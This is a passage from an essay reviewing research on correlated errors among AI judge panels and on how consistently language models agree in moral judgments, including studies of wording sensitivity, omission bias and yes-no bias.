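Hossain and colleagues, whose ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, also tested newer commercial systems. In their main test, a judge sees a request with two AI-written replies and picks the better one, and an answer key records the correct choice. The ten judges were five small open models (anyone can download and run them), each used with two different sets of instructions. The table compares them with six stronger commercial models on the same 400 questions.

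| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two sets of instructions each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six commercial models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
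| Six commercial models and the five open ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

(The vote in the first row is less accurate than the average judge because a tie counts as a wrong answer.)

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, but when one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 64 per cent of the time. That is 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. On these figures, the odds that one such judge has picked the better reply are about 11 to 1. If a second judge agrees, the odds rise to about 17 to 1, whereas agreement from an independent judge of the same accuracy would raise them to more than 120 to 1. The estimate is rough because models this good made only about 30 mistakes each, and the true correlation between their errors could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 0.68. Even 0.42 is more than twice the correlation for the open models.

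The strong commercial models and the weaker open ones shared few errors. The correlation between the errors of a commercial model and an open one averaged only 0.07, so adding the five open models to the six commercial ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83. It also raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But a vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3 per cent, because the weaker models also made more errors. On a second set of replies, which raters had compared for safety, the commercial models were much less accurate, and the vote of all eleven models was the best, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok.

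Counting every vote as separate evidence can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 questions from one category of the test and asked whether the ten open judges clearly preferred one set of replies to the other. They found a statistically significant difference in 79 per cent of the draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52 per cent when they counted each question once.

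### When fifteen models vote

Shared mistakes can make a panel less accurate than several of its members. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3 per cent, which four of the models beat on their own. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

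The vote did badly partly because the weakest model, which was right only 58 per cent of the time, counted as much as Gemini. But a vote among fifteen independent judges with the same accuracies would still have been right about 98 per cent of the time. The real vote fell short because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so a shared mistake could outnumber the correct answers.

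Only five of the questions were missed by all fifteen models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for the same kind of failure in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems.

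A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1 per cent of the problems. Seventeen such failures are too few for a precise comparison, but Chen estimates that the true excess is between 1.7 and 3.4 times the prediction. Average correlations between pairs therefore seem to understate how often all the models fail together, which would happen if a few questions caused every model to fail.

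The format of a question also affects how often a whole panel appears to fail. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, the whole panel failed on 12.7 per cent of them. With four options, some members of a large panel are bound to pick the right one by luck, which makes complete failure look rarer than it is. Lucky answers are even more likely on yes-or-no questions.

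### Hard questions and bad answer keys

Some of the shared error may come from questions that are hard for every judge. To see how much, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much the hundred people had disagreed about them, then simulated independent judges who did worse on the more disputed pairs. The real panel scored 72 per cent, while independent judges would have scored 94 per cent, and difficulty explained only 7 per cent of that gap. Sorting the pairs more finely raised the figure to 13.5 per cent. On the other two sets of language questions, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap.

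That test assumes that whatever divides people is also what makes a question hard for a language model. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the models' own failures, and the result depended on which models they used:

- Allowing for how many open models had missed a question left the error correlation between commercial models almost unchanged, at about 0.47.
- Allowing for how many other commercial models had missed it brought the correlation down to 0.28.

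The second adjustment may remove too much. If all the commercial models had learned the same mistake from the same text, the question would look hard by this measure even if it were easy. Difficulty probably explains some of the shared error, but these figures can't cleanly separate its effect from that of a common source.

A faulty answer key also makes independent judges look correlated, because every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and found that several were unfair. Two depended on an official resolution that the models hadn't seen, and another on a court ruling too recent for their training data. One answer option contradicted itself by giving the figure as "thirty percent (10%)".

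Errors in the answer key matter most when the judges are good. Suppose three judges each choose the wrong reply 5 per cent of the time, independently, and the key is wrong on 3 per cent of the questions. Each judge will appear wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.33, entirely because of the key. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10 per cent of the key's answers at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran that check on the open models, which made so many mistakes of their own that a few more hardly mattered, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok.

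Another of their results suggests that mistakes in the key aren't the whole explanation. On 14 of the 400 questions, at least five of the six commercial models were wrong. The open models usually chose the better reply about 63 per cent of the time, so if the key had been wrong on all 14 questions, they would have been marked wrong about that often. They were actually marked wrong about 44 per cent of the time. The key may be wrong on some of the 14 questions, but probably not on most of them.

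When the answer key consists of human opinions, it can be unclear whether the models or the people are wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and a group of people classified what had gone wrong for school pupils in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.77 with one another and 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels the people had agreed on. The scores would look the same whether the models or the people shared a misunderstanding, though the former is the more natural explanation.

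Forecasting questions have undisputed answers, because the event either happens or doesn't. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 such questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because sensible forecasters facing an uncertain event will have similar errors even when none of them has made a mistake. For example, if three forecasters each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads and it lands tails, all three have exactly the same error.

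The layout of a test can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of 24 models that differences in overall skill couldn't explain. The largest pattern was a tendency to choose certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options around, the errors followed the letter instead of the question, and most of the effect came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Little of the pattern remained when Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every arrangement. This is a reason to distrust correlations from tests that never shuffle their options, though it doesn't explain why strong models miss the same questions.

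### Shared text, similar training and copied outputs

Researchers usually suggest three sources for the remaining errors: overlapping training text, similar post-training and training on other models' outputs. All three are plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Overlapping training text is the most obvious possible explanation for shared mistakes, and the hardest to test. A clean experiment would train identical models on separate bodies of writing and compare their mistakes. None of these studies did that, and it would be expensive with large models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that every model learns the same narratives and the same estimates of how often things happen from the public internet. This fits the results but is so far only a conjecture.

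Post-training is easier to study because researchers can apply it themselves. Hossain and colleagues took three open models and trained each one further to pick the better reply, using GRPO, which rewards correct choices. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, whereas it would have risen if this kind of training made models err alike. DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, left the correlation about the same.

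This experiment is the closest to a direct test of post-training, but it was small. The GRPO training lasted 100 steps and used about 200 examples, and the result changed direction when the researchers left out some of the models. Companies train their assistants for far longer and on many more kinds of task. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training does contribute to shared mistakes, but they compared existing models, which may differ in many other respects. The GRPO experiment shows that a little extra training of this kind doesn't produce correlations as high as those of the commercial models, but it doesn't show what much more of it would do.

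There is clearer evidence that starting from the same model makes judges' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one Qwen model in the same way but with different random choices. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second copy to a panel raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

Using models with different internal designs doesn't seem to do much to prevent shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues' early results suggest that models with an alternative architecture called Mamba may not make sufficiently different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a more unusual judge called Jev, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared it with three ordinary language models on about 5,000 human-rated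 judgments. Where Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. The human ratings are again part of the problem, because the machines gave lower marks than people did on most of the rating scales. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

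Kohli had the nine judges assess the same 1,000 sentence pairs again, this time with instructions to think step by step. The correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent. Kohli attributes this to the judges reasoning alike, which amplifies the mistakes they share. Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the labels made almost no difference.

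Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could pass on errors directly, because the new model learns to reproduce the old one's answers whether they are right or wrong. An experiment by Goel and colleagues shows roughly how this might work, although they designed it to study something else. They had a small model label questions, then trained a larger model on those labels and, for comparison, trained the same larger model on the correct answers.

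Some knowledge clearly passed from the small model to the large one. On questions that the small model got right and the comparison model got wrong, the model trained on the small one's labels was right 42 per cent of the time. Mistakes may have passed too. On questions that the small model got wrong and the comparison model got right, the model trained on its labels was wrong 28 per cent of the time. Some of those errors would have happened even with correct labels, so the small model's labels caused errors on at most 28 per cent of these questions.

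Companies seldom publish their training data, so it is unknown how much distillation contributes to the errors that commercial systems share. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, rules out copying within a company but not between companies. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such close agreement is very unlikely to be chance, but it does not establish what the models had in common.

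### Similar answers where none is correct

Models also resemble one another on requests that have no correct answer, where neither hard questions nor a faulty answer key can explain the similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests, for example to write a metaphor about time or a description of some phone cases. They report detailed results for 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times. They used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases about the phone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our".

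Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other more than two unrelated texts. They selected pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of these still had similarity scores above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar style. This doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs that Jiang and colleagues compared scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

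Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of them compared time to a river. The metaphors about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People might compare time to a river just as often, but neither team asked any to write metaphors.

Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear but suggest overlapping training data or text generated by other models. Their results make a common source more likely, since difficulty can't be the cause. But the results can't show how often models share errors, because a dull metaphor about time isn't necessarily wrong.

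### Accurate panels are still usually right

Errors can be highly correlated and still be rare. If two judges are wrong on the same 1 per cent of questions and right on all the others, their errors have a correlation of 1, but their joint verdict is still right 99 times in 100. Defenders of AI panels can also point out that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, voting together, picked the better reply 93.3 per cent of the time despite an error correlation of 0.56.

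Agreement is also some evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's judges were right on 90.9 per cent of the sentence pairs on which they all agreed, but their majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of the rest. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a weaker link between agreement and accuracy in repeated answers from a single model. Models from the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025, answered each science and mathematics question 50 times. In all twelve sets of results, the more consistent answers were more likely to be right.

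These results are a good reason to trust an accurate panel, but most of the panel's accuracy comes from the individual judges. Individually, GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok were right 92 per cent of the time on average, and voting raised that by little more than one percentage point.

The defence also depends on knowing that the judges are accurate on the kind of question at hand, which their agreement doesn't establish. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports similar errors on medical questions, using eight answers to each question generated with the same underlying model. On MedQA, a standard medical test, 13.4 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a harder test for specialists, the eight answers agreed on 29 per cent of the questions,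 and 79 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong.

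## How far do AI systems agree on moral questions?

Moral questions have no answer key that all sides would accept, so researchers can't measure how often a unanimous panel is wrong about them, as they can with medical test questions. They can still count how often AI moral judges give the same verdict, compare those verdicts with people's, and check whether a verdict changes when the question is reworded. The results give some indirect evidence about whether the judges share a common source.

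### Five models and a hundred scenarios

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from competing companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Some were trolley problems, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Others concerned loyalty, authority, sacredness, or policies such as rationing care in a pandemic. Each model judged each scenario three times, choosing between two verdicts, and Madur used the one it chose more often.

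The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. Two judges who each approve 95 per cent of all acts will agree about 90 per cent of the time even if neither reads the question. Madur therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Madur's figures imply that two models gave different verdicts about 9.6 per cent of the time, while two verdicts picked at random from the whole set would differ about 44 per cent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.096/0.44, or 0.78.

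All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, alpha was 0.08, which is close to chance. Philosophers also dispute many of these 21, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, breaking a harmless taboo and editing the genes of embryos.

Madur separated the unanimous scenarios from the rest after seeing the verdicts, which exaggerates the contrast between the two groups. Five judges form ten pairs. Six pairs agree if one judge dissents, and four agree if two dissent, so agreement on the disputed scenarios couldn't exceed six pairs in ten. The average was 5.4, which works out at about 15 scenarios in which four judges agreed and 6 in which only three did. Five coin tosses would average about 4.7, excluding those in which all five coins matched, so the judges agreed slightly more than chance would predict.

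Madur also ran the models with reasoning mode on, so that they worked through each scenario before answering. Agreement on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 pairs to 6.7, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Ten of the 21 disputed scenarios moved towards agreement and four moved away. In four of the 79 scenarios the models had agreed on, one model now disagreed. Madur treats the improvement as suggestive because it wouldn't pass a statistical correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Some of it would probably have happened without reasoning. The models don't always repeat their verdicts, so scenarios picked because the models disagreed once will tend to show more agreement the next time.

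The choice of scenarios also matters. Madur wrote all of them, and no panel of ethicists reviewed them. Half are variants of one another that differ in wording or in someone's race, age or job, so there are at most 70 distinct cases. Many of the classic ones appear in textbooks and blogs that the models were almost certainly trained on. Madur points out that the models may have memorised the usual answers to these instead of working them out, in which case their agreement has a common source.

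The agreement rates don't show whether that happened. Two judges with independent errors who were each right 95 per cent of the time would agree on about 90 per cent of questions, and five such judges would be unanimous on about 77 per cent. Madur's models come close to both figures, but their agreement rates would be exactly the same if all five were wrong on 30 of the 79 scenarios they all agreed on.

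### The reasons models give

Goldman thought that a second expert's agreement adds weight if the expert reached the conclusion by a separate route. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected the reasons that models and people gave for their moral verdicts on 500 short items from ETHICS, a public collection. The items covered everyday wrongs, excuses, fairness, welfare and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

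Those three leading models agreed with one another on 91.2 per cent of verdicts on average, compared with 88.1 per cent for the five people. The difference is small, and the samples are too small to show that it holds generally. Each of the three models matched the human majority on 88 or 89 per cent of the items.

These averages allow a rough check on whether the models depart from the human majority independently, using the majority as an answer key. If they did, two of the three models would both depart from it on about 1.3 per cent of items. The published figures imply about 7 per cent, a correlation of about 0.56. That is as high as the correlation between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on questions with an answer key. However, Machidon and colleagues don't treat the majority as moral truth, and any items it got wrong could inflate the correlation, as mistakes in an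 answer key do.

The models' reasons were also more alike than the people's. When a judge could name several principles, Machidon and colleagues compared two judges by dividing the number of principles both named by the number at least one of them named. When a judge had to choose one reason, the researchers counted how often two judges chose the same one. The last column compares people with all seven models.

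| Reasons for the verdict | Between leading models | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an act wrong | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Principles that bear on the excuse | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

In one item, the question is whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people rejected it because stealing a car has nothing to do with how to pay a toll, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the excuse cases, models chose "morally wrong" as the main reason more than half the time, whereas people most often chose "irrelevant". People also appealed to promises more than to any other principle in these cases,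 while models rarely appealed to them.

Sometimes the models reached a different verdict from the people because they had different priorities. In one case, a salesman says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people thought this was reasonable, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all thought it wasn't. The people all had broadly Central European backgrounds, so their agreement may also reflect a shared habit.

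A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. When Madur's models switched to reasoning mode, they changed the ethical theory they named more often than they changed the verdict. Claude changed its verdict on 1 per cent of scenarios and its theory on 9 per cent, while DeepSeek changed its verdict on 8 per cent and its theory on 19 per cent. This also weakens Madur's more hopeful result. Gemini described its verdicts as utilitarian (based on consequences) 59 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.5 named duties and rules more often than consequences. If those labels were reliable, the two models would often have reached the same verdict for different reasons, which is what a panel needs.

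### A shared preference for care and fairness

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, used it to compare models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. They gave the models 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each kind of concern. Every model chose the actions based on care and fairness most often and rarely chose those based on sanctity and loyalty.

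Jotautaitė and colleagues note that this profile roughly matches the morality of rich Western democracies, where all these models come from. They think the models absorbed it from their training data. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) found a similar emphasis on fairness and avoiding harm in a wider group, including DeepSeek, from China, and Mistral, from France. So a model can show this emphasis without having a Western developer, although developers everywhere probably use much of the same text. The eight models differed more in how willing they were to decide and how they defended their choices. Neuman and colleagues tentatively attribute the models' shared caution and concern about harm to post-training, but in commercial systems they couldn't separate its effects from those of earlier training.

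The evidence for a common profile has a weakness. GPT-4o wrote the 1,079 dilemmas and graded their quality, and Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to make all six actions equally appealing. The models might have converged on the caring action simply because it was the most sensible one, if that was usually the case. The format of the question also affected the answers. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity from a list, but often endorsed it when it was the only option.

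If the profile is real, it limits the evidence a panel can add on any question that sets care against loyalty or sanctity. For example, if a son must decide whether to report his father's minor tax fraud, someone who knows the profile can predict that most of the panel will give little weight to family loyalty. On Barnett's account, agreement that an onlooker could have predicted adds no evidence, however many judges there are.

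### When people are divided

Most of these studies use invented cases, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that called it acceptable. Because models have learned from Reddit, the researchers had each story rewritten and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum.

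The models matched commenters well when more than 90 per cent of them agreed, but less well as commenters became more divided. A panel of ten models did better than any single model, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas its share of "acceptable" verdicts still differed from the commenters' by about 30 percentage points, as it would if commenters split 50–50 and the panel split 80–20. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

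Russo and colleagues also sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while the people's ten most common made up 35.2 per cent. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the people's. Some difference is expected, because a large crowd of commenters will raise more considerations than ten models. Nine of the ten leading values were the same for both groups, but the models relied on them more heavily and left out most of the others.

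A panel that splits 80–20 where people split evenly might be responding to something that half the commenters missed, or it might have a leaning that comes from a common source. The commenters aren't an ideal standard, since anyone on the forum can read earlier replies before posting. But if the panel leans towards "acceptable" in one close dilemma after another, whatever the details, a common source is the more likely explanation.

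### When the wording changes the verdict

A panel's members usually receive the same question in the same words, so the wording is a shared influence on their verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much the wording matters, using 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or decline to judge. Pairs of models agreed on 63 to 77 per cent of the dilemmas. This is lower than in the studies by Madur and by Machidon and colleagues, partly because the judges had more verdicts to choose from.

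Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then changed the stories or the instructions and counted how often a model's verdict changed:

- Deleting a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. Asking the identical question again altered about as many, so this effect is no more than noise.
- Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3 per cent.
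- Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8 per cent, and moving the same instructions into the standing message that a developer sets before a conversation altered 22.5 per cent.

Madur's newer models were similarly steady under simple rewording, each keeping its verdict on at least nine of ten pairs. Point of view and the form of the instructions seem to matter more than the choice of words. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that responses also changed when the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

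Changes like these sometimes push several models the same way, which does more harm to a panel than pushing each in a different direction would. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. The researchers then kept his actions the same but replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him.

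The instructions had a similar effect across the whole set. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent only the story and let the models reply freely, 9.2 per cent of replies blamed the narrator, compared with 38.2 per cent when the instructions called for a verdict. Across all the changes of instruction, 1,715 verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator, and 395 switched the other way. A panel asked for a verdict and a panel left to reply freely could each reach broad agreement among its own members and still disagree with the other about who was at fault.

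### A bias towards doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for leanings that several models share. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people, chosen to represent the American population, and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas in which the action with better results might break a rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set a person's own interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

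Many people judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found that it was stronger in the AI models than in people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules doesn't explain the bias.

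The effect was very large in the dilemmas about self-interest. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

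Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed the bias towards inaction and tested for a yes–no bias, in which the advice depends on how the question is worded. For example, one version of a question asks whether you should leave an important meeting to help a roommate with a serious problem, and the other asks whether you should stay. Answering "no" to both gives opposite advice about the same situation. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models, according to 404 Media. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception in the second study.

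The yes–no bias is more clearly a mistake than the preference for inaction. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so preferring inaction is an error only on some moral views. But no moral view makes it right both to leave the meeting and to stay, so at least one of the two "no" answers must be wrong. If a whole panel shared the yes–no bias, it could be unanimous that you should stay under one wording and that you should leave under another.

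Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version without fine-tuning showed neither bias, and the version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither. The biases therefore apparently came from training the model as a chatbot, not from fine-tuning in general. Dolan quotes Maier as saying that they came from efforts to teach the model what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

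This is more direct evidence about post-training than the studies of questions with answer keys, but it comes from one family of models. If the same explanation holds for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, three companies produced the same leaning without copying one another's answers. Their judges would be like Knight and Leveson's students, who made the same mistakes without consulting one another.

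### Why do models answer "no"?

A model that answers "no" when a question ends with "answer yes or no" might favor the word "no", the last option, or rejecting what the question proposes. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations. Huang reused Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, almost all word for word, but varied the questions. Some asked whether the model approved of the action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang also switched the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with other labels, such as "A" and "B".

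An early version of the paper, from July 2026, found a large bias only in Claude models and almost none in GPT-5.5 or Gemini. The revised version covers 1.35 million trials with ten models, most at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. All 23 had some bias of this kind, and 20 still did after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The mix of biases differed between models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased towards the word "no". Huang's analysis suggests that Gemini 3 Flash had biases towards "no" and towards the first option that cancelled each other out, so it appeared almost unbiased. In GPT-5.6 Luna, reversing the question hardly changed the answers, but with neutral labels the model showed a sizeable bias towards one verdict, whichever label stood for it. More reasoning reduced that bias but did not remove it. In several Claude models,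 reasoning greatly reduced the overall bias.

Different biases are better for a panel than a shared one. If one model favours "no" and another favours the first option, they will make the same mistake less often than if both favour "no", and changing the order of the options will sometimes make them disagree. Huang therefore gives some reason to think that a panel of current models is less exposed to a common yes–no bias than Cheung and colleagues' results for four older models suggest. The experiments were not designed to test the preference for inaction, which all the current models could still share.

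Huang also found that much of the trouble comes from forcing a judgment into a one-word answer. When asked to say in their own words what they would do, the models chose one course of action in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies. Two other AI systems read the replies and almost always agreed on which course the model had chosen. The replies also matched the models' ratings of the same actions on a numerical scale.

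With the response biases removed, most models ranked the dilemmas in a similar order. The early version reports that pairs of leading models shared an average of 59 per cent of the variation in their rankings, compared with 43 per cent for a model and people. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception. Huang's scale runs from −1 for keeping to a moral rule to +1 for accepting a sacrifice that does more good. On one dilemma Gemini scored +0.99, while the leading models averaged −0.67. Its free answers and stated reasons supported the same view, so the disagreement didn't come from the response format. Gemini dissented in a different way in Madur's results, where it was the only model to break from a unanimous verdict on one trolley problem once reasoning was turned on. A model that dissents like this is useful on a panel because its agreement with the others is harder to predict.

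### Agreement comes easily on easy questions

Response biases have the most effect when a model is close to undecided. Huang found that a model gave the same verdict in every format when its ratings clearly favoured one side, but that its verdicts varied with the format when its ratings were near the middle of the scale. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this pattern. When they altered the story, verdicts that blamed the other person changed 9 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for verdicts that blamed nobody.

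They also examined the written reasoning of three models for signs that the models were rechecking their conclusions. When one model rechecked its conclusion on a dilemma, the others usually did too. The models agreed 81.7 per cent of the time on dilemmas that prompted little rechecking, but only 24.6 per cent of the time on those that prompted a lot. So the models tend to find the same dilemmas difficult, and they disagree on many of them. This is the milder of the two kinds of correlation, because a user who sees the models disagree can at least tell that the question is hard.

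It also means that a panel agrees most readily on the questions where people need its advice least. Russo and colleagues remark that most people already know it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a verdict can become at most one percentage point surer, however many judges agree. People have more to gain from advice about assisted suicide, or about whether to report a relative to the police, but on questions like these the models are more likely to disagree or to change their verdict when the wording changes.

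However, Russo and colleagues' models strongly favoured one side on some dilemmas that divided Reddit's commenters almost evenly. These exceptions matter most to the argument from agreement, because agreement there would tell people something they didn't already know if the judges' errors were independent. But these are also the dilemmas where a shared leaning towards inaction, autonomy or "acceptable" could most easily decide the verdict, because the arguments on each side are closely balanced.

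## Is agreement among AI systems evidence of moral truth?

If five AI systems all answer that a nurse was wrong to lie to a dying patient, their agreement might support any of three claims:

- The lie was wrong.
- There are moral truths for the systems to find, as moral realists believe.
- The systems report accurately what people think about such lies.

The evidence for one of these can be good while the evidence for the others is poor. If most people were mistaken about lying to the dying, a panel could report their opinion perfectly and still be wrong about the nurse. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar distinction when they ask whether future decision-makers will reach moral agreement that is both widespread and accurate.

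The claim about human opinion is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask people. Agreement between AI systems is a poor substitute for asking. On dilemmas that split Reddit commenters almost evenly, Russo and colleagues' models often heavily favored one side. Most people who hope to learn from the judgments that Neuman and colleagues call "broadly convergent" are interested in the other two claims.

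### Agreement between different kinds of AI

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that people seem to know things that nobody can verify, for example that stars go on existing after they pass out of the observable universe. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but it also gave them a general ability to reason that works for philosophy. Developers who set out to build clear thinkers should be able to do at least as well.

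Two of the plans in the post involve agreement. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers prefer. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This can work if recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Developers could train several systems at each stage and trust the conclusions they agree on.

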